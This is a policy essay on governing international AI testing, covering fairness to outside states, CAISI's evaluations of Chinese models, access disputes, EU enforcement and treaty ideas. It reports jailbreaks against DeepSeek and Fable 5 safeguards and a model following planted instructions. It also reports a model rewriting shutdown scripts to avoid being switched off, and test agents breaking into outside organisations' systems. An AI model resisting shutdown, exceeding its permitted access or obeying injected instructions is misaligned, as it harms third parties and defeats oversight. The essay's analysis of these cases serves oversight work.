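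The law professor Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, divides these claims more practically. Stewart argues that global regulators tend to favour powerful states and well-organised businesses and disregard everyone else. People can influence a regulator by sharing in its decisions, by having the authority to make it account for its actions and provide a remedy, or through weaker means such as a hearing without a vote and a duty on the regulator to give reasons.

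Stewart doubts that giving outsiders votes is often the answer. Powerful members rarely want to share votes, a larger electorate may make the body less effective, and it is hard to find anyone who can speak for scattered people. Outsiders also cannot use most accountability mechanisms, which belong to voters, superiors, supervisors and funders. They can go to court, but only if they have a legal right to enforce. The remaining options are hearings and stated reasons for decisions, which are easier for a regulator to grant.

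For the 30 states, the division might look like this:

| | Vote | Hearing | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members outside the group | On the task, renewal and recall | At any time | For every decision |
| Non-member states | None | When the ten plan the next round of tests | When the ten refuse a request |
| Tested companies | None | Before publication | For each finding they dispute |
| People affected | None | Through a complaints office | In the public report |

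A duty to give reasons can also help states outside the group fix gaps in its testing. If the ten members have to explain why they did not test in Hausa, and the reason is that none of their staff speak it, Nigeria can offer them a Hausa speaker.

Grant and Keohane count market pressure and damage to reputation as forms of "accountability", while Stewart would reserve the word for cases in which an identifiable person can obtain a remedy. Stewart's narrower definition is safer for a body writing a mandate, because under the broader one the ten could claim to be accountable after holding a public meeting, even if they changed nothing.

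### Indonesia and the influenza samples

Influenza research had a similar division between a few expert laboratories and everyone else. For decades, national laboratories sent samples of influenza viruses to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Every country relied on a handful of specialised laboratories, in cities such as Atlanta, London, Melbourne and Tokyo, to analyse the samples, watch for dangerous changes and choose strains for vaccines.

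The WHO also passed samples to pharmaceutical companies. *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (Kamradt-Scott and Lee, 2011) reports that the companies developed and patented vaccines that Indonesia could not buy. Indonesia had more confirmed human cases of H5N1 avian influenza, and more deaths, than any other country. Irwin, writing about Indonesia's health diplomacy, says the country feared that companies would sell it vaccines made from its own viruses at prices it couldn't afford.

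In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending virus samples. The American Society of International Law quotes an Indonesian complaint that "when the pandemic occurs, they survive and we die." Indonesia was willing to share again if every country had an equal opportunity to get vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Indonesia also complained about procedure. WHO guidance from 2005 had promised that the laboratories would not pass samples outside the network without the permission of the country that supplied them, but an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's agreement. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), which sets out the Indonesian position, therefore treats the dispute as one about trust as well as money.

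Withholding the samples was a risky way to bargain. If the virus had begun to spread easily between people, the laboratories might have noticed too late, and Indonesians would have been among the first to die. But the tactic got the attention of governments that had ignored the problem. In a joint statement with the WHO on 16 February 2007, Indonesia agreed to resume sharing, although it sent few samples. That May the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, called for new rules. While governments were negotiating them, the H1N1 pandemic of 2009 strengthened Indonesia's complaint, because rich countries had already reserved most of the early vaccine.

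The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the Assembly adopted in May 2011, treats sharing viruses and sharing benefits as equally important. Countries are to send samples promptly, and the network's laboratories should not seek patents on them. A company that wants samples has to sign a contract with the WHO. A vaccine maker, for example, can promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO and supply another 10% at an affordable price. The companies that use the network also pay half its running costs, about $28 million a year at the start.

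The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, and the promised vaccine becomes available only once a pandemic has begun. Companies can also increasingly work from a virus's genetic sequence, which they may get without signing anything. Still, Indonesia's complaint about fairness led to binding contracts with companies.

### What outsiders could offer AI testers

Indonesia could bargain because the laboratories needed its viruses. The ten can test an American model without anything from Indonesia, so outsiders in AI testing have less power. But they have some things good testing requires, including speakers of local languages, experts who know how local banks and hospitals work, and reports of what has gone wrong. A government that sends in reports of AI-assisted fraud and never hears back may stop sending them, and the testers would lose an early warning.

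The ten should therefore promise something in return, in writing, before they ask for help. They might reserve 10% of their test tasks for requests from states outside the group. In a round of 2,000 tasks, that is 200, enough to measure one success rate to within about 7 percentage points. A state that provides evaluators would get the full results of the tests they worked on, and its staff would learn how to run later tests.

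The influenza contracts could also be a model. The WHO can't regulate drug companies, but it can refuse samples to a company that won't sign. Similarly, the 30 could share detailed incident reports from many countries only with developers that promise to fix the faults everywhere, not just in their largest markets. This would probably work less well than it did for influenza, because a developer can pay contractors for Swahili data, whereas a new virus is hard to find outside the places where it is spreading.

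### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested a series of Chinese models for its own government, under instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan. It needed no permission to test most of them because they were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them. The tests illustrate what a company faces when a foreign government examines its product.

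NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first. CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in its working material. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

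In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece". Hartford builds uncensored open models and so has a stake in the argument, but some of the objections are good. Outsiders can't reproduce private benchmarks. CAISI measured how often models repeated the Chinese government's narratives but ran no matching test for American ones. And the report discussed downloads alongside security risks, although a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers sends no data to China. Other objections are weaker. Hartford complained that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. Hartford also stressed that the report contains no evidence of hidden backdoors, but NIST doesn't list backdoors among its findings.

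CAISI's later evaluations are more careful. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier.

To get that figure, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

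p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It fits these numbers to all the results and converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then looks for the date when the best American model was at V4's level.

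The result depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests but solved 46% of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with GPT-5.5's 79%. CAISI weights each subject equally, so the single set of puzzles counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute separately estimated that open models were four to seven months behind.

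In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) prints the company's claims next to CAISI's comments. No publicly known attack hijacked the model, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The same month, Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a practice network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes called the results preliminary and warned that the network had no active defenders.

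A Chinese developer has much to lose from such findings. An article in Just Security uses CAISI's results to argue for restricting Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and then spent years removing.

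### What a right of reply would have changed

Suppose CAISI had been working for the 30 states under a mandate that gave developers a right of reply. It would have sent DeepSeek a draft with the scores, settings and reasons for its conclusions, but without secret test questions. DeepSeek would have had ten working days to answer. CAISI would have corrected the mistakes it acknowledged, responded to the other points, and published the reply with the report. DeepSeek could not have delayed publication or changed the verdict.

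A reply would have helped most with the eight-month figure. CAISI contrasted it with DeepSeek's own benchmark results, which put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier. But DeepSeek's technical paper, quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), put the model "3 to 6 months behind" the frontier, not two. Readers would have seen a much smaller disagreement if the report had included that estimate.

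Developers can also catch errors in how evaluators set up a model. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a custom prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI found and used the prompt, but another institute could have missed it. CAISI's report took all of Z.ai's claims from material Z.ai had published before the test, so Z.ai had no chance to answer CAISI's comments on them.

DeepSeek might also have asked in 2025 for a fairer test of political bias, and CAISI should have agreed. An evaluator that checks models for one government's falsehoods should ask every model similar questions about other governments, including the evaluator's own. This matters even more for a group that claims to act for 30 states. If a benchmark has to stay secret, a neutral specialist could inspect its questions and confirm that they are fair.

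But a reply would probably not have changed the finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large for a different prompt to explain, and Concordia AI, an evaluator DeepSeek hired, later found a similar weakness in a newer model. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that determined attempts to get round the safeguards lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In tests without extra guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, although it often seemed to recognise this kind of test. DeepSeek paid for the work but agreed the fee in advance and could not review, revise or veto the findings. Having accepted those terms from an evaluator it hired, DeepSeek would have little reason to call them unfair if 30 states set them.

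Waiting for a company's reply can delay warnings about a dangerous model. Britain and the United States published their Kimi K3 results a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it was due to release the weights. A ten-day wait would have delayed publication past that date. In such cases the group could publish a provisional result at once, with space for the company's reply, and update it when the reply arrives. Members would still struggle to stop a minister from using the report to promote national products, as Lutnick did, but they could keep such statements out of the report itself and release it in all 30 countries at the same time.

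### Countries and languages that testers leave out

UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN report which found that 118 countries took part in none of the main international AI governance initiatives, while seven, all of them developed, took part in every one. The 118 are about 61% of UN members. They now have seats at the UN's Global Dialogue, but it does no testing, so the seats give them no influence over what evaluators look for. An evaluation body with 30 members would also exclude most of them.

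Their absence affects the results. In late 2025 CAISI measured how often another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with the Chinese government's talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested the model only in English would have called it relatively uncensored.

Safeguards may vary in the same way. The Network's largest joint test covered nine languages, but not Spanish, Arabic, Bengali or Indonesian. If a model's safeguards fail badly in one language out of 30, evaluators who test ten of the 30 at random have a one in three chance of finding the failure. Their actual chance would probably be lower, because evaluators tend to choose widely spoken languages, for which developers have also done the most work. An attacker who knows about the failure can use that language from anywhere, so the gap endangers people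 in the group's own countries as well as those outside it.

Translation fills only part of this gap. A test of whether a model will help with fraud, written in Washington and translated into Swahili, may refer mostly to bank cheques and social security numbers. A Kenyan evaluator would know to ask about mobile money, which many people in Kenya use to pay for things. This is a good reason to hear from outside states while the ten are still planning, because once the tests are over, those states can only object to what is missing.

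Individuals would need somewhere to take a complaint. The World Bank has had an Inspection Panel since 1993. People can complain to it that a project has harmed them because the Bank broke its own policies. The panel investigates and reports to the Bank's board, but can't award compensation. A nurses' association might tell a similar office for AI testing that a model gives dangerous advice in Bengali and that the ten have never tested for this. The office could require the ten to run the test or explain publicly why they won't. It would need to accept complaints from groups, because few individuals could show that a missing test had harmed them.

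### When a test harms an outsider

In 2026, some AI tests caused harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, although it had not agreed to take part in any test. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face fended them off, but only with effort and the help of open-weight models. After the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered real companies' systems.

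Anthropic's assessment of its own four cases shows how this can happen. Evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems around them were real.

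An entrusted test involves more parties than a company's test of its own model, so it is harder for a victim to know whom to blame. Suppose an institute designs a hacking test for the 30 states and runs it on the developer's computers. A contractor leaves a connection open, and the model shuts down a clinic's booking system in a non-member state. The institute can blame the contractor, the contractor can blame the developer's model, and the developer can say that the 30 states asked for the test.

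International law partly addresses accountability to outsiders. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A government institute's conduct counts as the state's own, even if its staff exceeded their instructions. A private laboratory's conduct usually counts as the state's only if the state gave it governmental powers by law, or directed or controlled what it did.

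The breach is harder to establish. France holds that a state which intrudes into French computer systems can violate French sovereignty. The United Kingdom does not accept that international law contains a separate rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations. If a British institute's test accidentally disrupted a French hospital, the two governments might disagree about whether Britain had broken international law.

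The wider body could also be responsible. The commission's 2011 articles on international organisations make an organisation responsible for what its own staff do. If a state places an institute at the organisation's disposal, the organisation is responsible for the institute's conduct only where it has effective control over that conduct. A body that lets the ten choose their methods and run their own tests would rarely have such control. The articles also apply only to organisations with their own legal personality. The G7 and the Network probably have none, so responsibility for a test in their name would stay with the states that ran it.

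Under both sets of articles, an injured state can pursue each state or organisation responsible for the same wrongful act, but it can't recover more than it lost. Australia's administration of Nauru, a small Pacific island, is a close precedent for the ten testing for the 30. In 1947 the UN General Assembly approved an agreement that made Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom the island's joint administrators. Australia governed it on behalf of all three, and phosphate mining ruined much of the land. In 1989 Nauru, by then independent, sued Australia alone at the International Court of Justice. Australia objected that the court could not judge its conduct without also judging its two partners.

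In 1992 the court rejected that objection and let the case go ahead, but left open whether Australia would have to pay for all the damage or only a share. The two countries settled the next year for 107 million Australian dollars, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed 12 million each. A state harmed by one of the ten could therefore begin by suing whichever member seemed most responsible, but it would still need a court with jurisdiction over that member.

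The clinic itself could not go to that court, which hears only disputes between states. It might sue in a national court, but international organisations often have immunity there. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, causing an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts upheld its immunity without hearing the merits of those claims. The UN later apologised.

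The 30 should not leave outsiders to depend on these rules. They could add a clause to the mandate:

> If an institute learns that its test has entered or damaged an outside system, it tells the owner within 24 hours and provides the records needed to repair the damage. A common fund pays the owner's reasonable costs, whether or not anyone was at fault, and may then recover the money from whoever caused the harm. If the owner disputes the amount, an independent arbitrator decides.

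The clinic would be paid first, and the institute, the contractor and the developer could argue about blame afterwards. The clinic would not have to prove fault, which matters because the evidence would be in logs it has never seen. But this rule might make institutes reluctant to run the most dangerous tests, which are often the most useful. All 30 members should therefore pay into the fund, since all of them asked for the testing, and an institute that ignored the containment rules should repay the fund from its own budget.

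## Getting access and acting on results

A report that a new model can break into hospital networks protects no hospital until somebody acts on it. Enforcement takes four steps, and in the 30-state case different parties control them:

| Step | What has to happen | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Evaluators get the version of the model they need | The developer and the host state |
| Acceptance | Governments agree that the finding is sound and serious | The 30 members |
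| Consequence | Somebody fines the developer or restricts the model | Governments with power over the developer or its market |
| Compliance | The developer fixes or withdraws the model, and somebody checks | The developer, under pressure |

The ten can negotiate for access and argue for their findings, but they may have no control over what happens after they report. Some of their governments could act under national law, but they would be acting on their own behalf.

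### How Britain lost and regained access

Evaluators can get access to a model because its developer volunteers it, because a law compels the developer to provide it, or because the host state arranges it. Britain's AI Security Institute has relied on voluntary agreements, which usually let it test models before release, but in September 2026 it suddenly lost such access.

Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but noted that the institute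 had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a US official whose explanation began "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

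In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not list them all, and added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The interruption seems to have been temporary for at least some models. But a similar interruption could cause an entrusted group to miss a reporting deadline, even if everybody later called it a misunderstanding.

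Voluntary access can also make an evaluator cautious. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs of AI agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has shown any link between that finding and the loss of access to Mythos 5.1. Still, evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will wonder whether another embarrassing finding could lose them access.

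Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. In August, Narayan had declined to rule out a law. Such a law would let Britain punish a developer that refused testing, but mainly by threatening its British business. It would not stop the United States from forbidding the developer to cooperate.

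### The June 2026 directive

The United States had already done something close to that. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later Anthropic received an export control directive suspending access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

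The company switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to what a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). All were American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

Foreign evaluators had little protection against losing access. The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the directive would have barred its staff from checking later fixes. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

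Bringing evaluators to the developer's offices would not have helped, because the directive restricted access by nationality, wherever the evaluators worked. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could breach such controls if a foreign employee or contractor used the model indirectly, through an internal tool that passed on requests. A Japanese evaluator working beside American colleagues in San Francisco would have had to stop, as would a Kenyan on exchange at the American institute. Of the ten institutes, only the American one could have continued, using just its American staff.

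An order like this could matter even more for a model that a company keeps for internal use. The order covered Anthropic's own employees, which suggests that the US government could apply similar controls to a model that no customer has used. The developer might lose foreign engineers who monitor the model, and foreign evaluators would have no public version to test instead. There would also be less pressure to end the restrictions. Large numbers of customers noticed the June shutdown immediately, but if the government cut off foreign access to an unreleased model, other countries might not even know that the model existed.

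A host state can also control access without issuing an order. Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the companies' partner lists will need government approval, although a White House official described participation as voluntary. A request would be harder for a company to challenge in court than an order, because there might be no formal decision to appeal.

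The 30 should therefore seek a written licence from the host state before they rely on any developer's promise. The licence could name the evaluators, cover models in internal use, and require 30 days' notice of withdrawal except in an emergency. The United States might refuse, but it would have something to gain from agreeing. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trusted cooperation needed in a shared crisis. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

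### Agreeing on what a finding means

The dispute behind the June directive also shows that two sides can accept the same test result but disagree about its importance. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government considered this serious enough to stop foreign access to the model.

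Anthropic repeated the work and found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. The company argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique therefore exposed no unusual ability. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. It also reports that CAISI, the US testing center, judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

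The two sides had no common scale for the severity of a bypass, so better measurements would not have settled this disagreement. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting one. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, because other models already offered the same help.

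The 30 could use these criteria but should set their own scores for triggering action. The draft's example of the most severe kind of bypass is one that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. That may suit a company deciding when to call in its engineers urgently, but a body that wants to prevent such an attack needs to act earlier.

### What the EU can do about a dangerous model

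The EU can take every step, from getting access to a model to punishing its developer, under one law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information and evaluate a model, and can use outside experts to do so. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it can then ask the developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

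A developer that fails to comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same limit for refusing access to a model and for giving misleading information.

The developer can respond before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The developer can also offer to reduce a risk before the Commission requests any measure. If the Commission accepts, it can make the promise binding and close the case. This would often be the quickest way to get a fault fixed, though the 30 might not learn what evidence led to the settlement.

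A finding by the ten would not automatically trigger these powers, because the Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about risk at EU level. A report for the 30 could give the Commission a reason to begin an evaluation. To rely on the ten's testing directly, it would probably have to appoint one of their institutes under EU law. Any restriction would cover only the EU market. That market is large enough to matter to a developer, but people elsewhere would still be exposed to the risk.

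### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of these powers may come from accidents during testing. In October 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations. It asked about their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*).

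In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, although the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover models that a company is still testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

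Both sides can find support in the Act. Its exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world. But lawmakers evidently had deliberate real-world trials in mind, not accidents. Article 55 helps the Commission more. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. A developer could answer that it owes this duty only for models it has put on the market.

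The Commission's argument seems strongest when the escaped model is a version of one already on sale in Europe, and weakest when the developer never intended to release it. If the courts took the narrow view, the EU could do little about some of the models that most worry evaluators until their developers tried to sell them. The Commission could still act on an accident that the Act covered, but it would have no clear right to inspect an unreleased model before anything went wrong.

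### How the Financial Action Task Force puts pressure on non-members

The 30 states share no law like the AI Act, and neither do the members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 members are 38 countries (including Russia, which is suspended) and two regional organisations, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies. The FATF cannot fine any of them, so it publishes lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering.

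Assessors from other countries first examine a country's laws and how well they work. A country that does badly usually gets at least a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF's members can place it on the "grey list" and agree an action plan with it. They put the most dangerous countries on a "black list" and call on governments to make banks check dealings with them more carefully, or even restrict those dealings. To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its plan and let assessors visit to confirm the reforms.

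The FATF does not call for such checks on grey-listed countries, but many banks make them because they fear penalties from their own regulators. In the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country joins the list. Using payment records, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect, with up to 10% fewer payments arriving from abroad.

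This pressure does change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF wanted. It is much less clear that the standards reduce crime. Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter complained in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) that hardly anyone had seriously tried to find out. A similar list for AI could lead developers to accept tests without making their models much safer.

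Many listed countries also consider the process unfair, because they had no vote on the rules or on their own listing. The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But it has never listed the United States, although its assessors found in 2016 that American rules for identifying companies' real owners did not meet its standard. To test such rules for *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms to set up companies for them. Firms in tax havens were more likely to demand proper identification than firms in rich countries.

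The harm can also fall on people who had nothing to do with the failure, such as a family waiting for money from a relative abroad. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on countries with larger financial systems and give the poorest countries more time. This should reduce the harm, but members still make the decision.

The 30 would have trouble copying the FATF's main source of power, which is that most listed countries need banks in member states more than those banks need them. With frontier AI, the 30 would often be the more dependent side, because many of them use American models and have no comparable model of their own. Putting the United States on a list would probably only provoke retaliation.

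They could instead list the developers that refuse tests, including any from their own countries. Governments could stop buying those developers' models for public hospitals, and insurers might charge more to cover companies that use them. To avoid the FATF's fairness problem, the 30 should apply one published rule to every developer and, before listing one, let any state where people use its models comment.

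### When accepting a test pays

Whether a list or a fine works depends on what a refusal would cost the developer. In a simple model, a company that cares only about money accepts testing if

C < p × q × L,

where C is the cost of accepting, p is the chance that others discover a refusal, q is the chance that states then act, and L is the revenue at stake. The cost includes staff time, delay and the risk of leaked secrets. "Refusal" here also covers secretly giving evaluators a weaker model, which is why p can be less than 1.

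Suppose C is $200 million, p is 0.5 and L is $3 billion. If q is 0.2, the expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 0.2 × $3 billion = $300 million, so accepting is cheaper. If q is 0.1, the expected loss is $150 million, so refusing is cheaper. The company is indifferent when q is about 0.13. Small doubts about whether governments will act can therefore make even a large threatened loss ineffective.

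The members could also make testing cheaper for the developer. If a shared secure facility and a fixed timetable reduced C to $100 million, the developer would be better off accepting a test even with q at 0.1. This may be easier than persuading 30 governments to be braver. It would not work if the developer mainly feared that a test would reveal something bad, because a better facility would not remove that risk.

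Under the EU's rules, the Commission cannot miss an open refusal of its demand, so p is 1. If accepting costs the developer with a turnover of €20 billion €200 million, and it expects at most the €600 million fine for refusing, accepting is cheaper when the chance of the maximum fine is above one third. A credible threat to restrict its model would increase the developer's potential loss and lower that threshold.

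The model leaves out a good deal:

- Testing can benefit the developer by finding faults before customers do, or by reassuring buyers.
- A delay costs more if rivals do not accept tests, so one company's choice depends on the others'.
- The revenue at stake affects the chance that states act. If a developer earns $3 billion in the 30 states, many of their hospitals and businesses probably use its model, and governments may hesitate to take it away.
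- A host state may forbid the company to accept. Anthropic could not have bought its way out of the June directive by accepting the cost of a foreign test.

It also treats refusal as a single decision, but a developer might send documents late, offer a short session with the model, and negotiate for months without ever refusing. The mandate should therefore set a date after which incomplete access counts as refusal.

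### Treaties that would add enforcement

Several treaty proposals try to connect testing with a response. They differ mainly in what the technical body checks and who has to act when it finds a violation:

| Proposal | What the technical body does | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Certifies that states properly oversee AI | Other states, through trade restrictions |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Oversees audits of large models and developers | The network of institutes, which can pause development |
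| Agreement against premature superintelligence | Tracks AI chips and verifies limits on training | The coalition's members, with sanctions or stronger measures |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) sets out the certification scheme. States would create an organisation to certify countries instead of companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling specialised chips to those countries. The idea draws partly on the FATF but adds a trade penalty that governments agree on in advance. Its weakness is that customs officers would have to find out whether anyone in an uncertified country had used AI to help design a product such as a washing machine.

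Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a more direct response in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of AI development above a set amount of computing power, and could pause that development if the risks were unacceptable. This comes closest to giving the ten institutes real enforcement power, but it would also let them decide what risk is acceptable, a choice the 30 should keep. The institutes would still need the host state to enforce a pause if a developer ignored it.

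*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes to deal with the host states by making them founders of the agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs. Its technical body would track AI chips and check how their owners use them, and members could act against dangerous development even in countries that had not joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet. Even if the United States and China did agree, smaller members might find it hard to make either one comply.

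Chips may be smaller states' best source of pressure. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. A coalition that included the Netherlands could threaten the supply of chips that a developer and its host state both need. But the machines also contain American technology, and the Dutch government would risk a major dispute with Washington if it used them to enforce a test result on behalf of 29 other countries. It would probably take that risk only if the danger were grave and well documented.

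### When a member protects its own company

If an American model crosses the 30 states' threshold for cyberattacks, the US government could tell the American institute, one of the ten, to report that the result is inconclusive. Or the institute could report honestly, and the government could urge the other 29 members to do nothing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the institute's mandate now focuses on national security, which could give officials a respectable reason for interfering in either way.

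The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria shows how other states can respond. From 2015, a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) identified those responsible. In October 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, two days before the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. The team closed the next month. But Russia had no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted by 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers. In 2021 they voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

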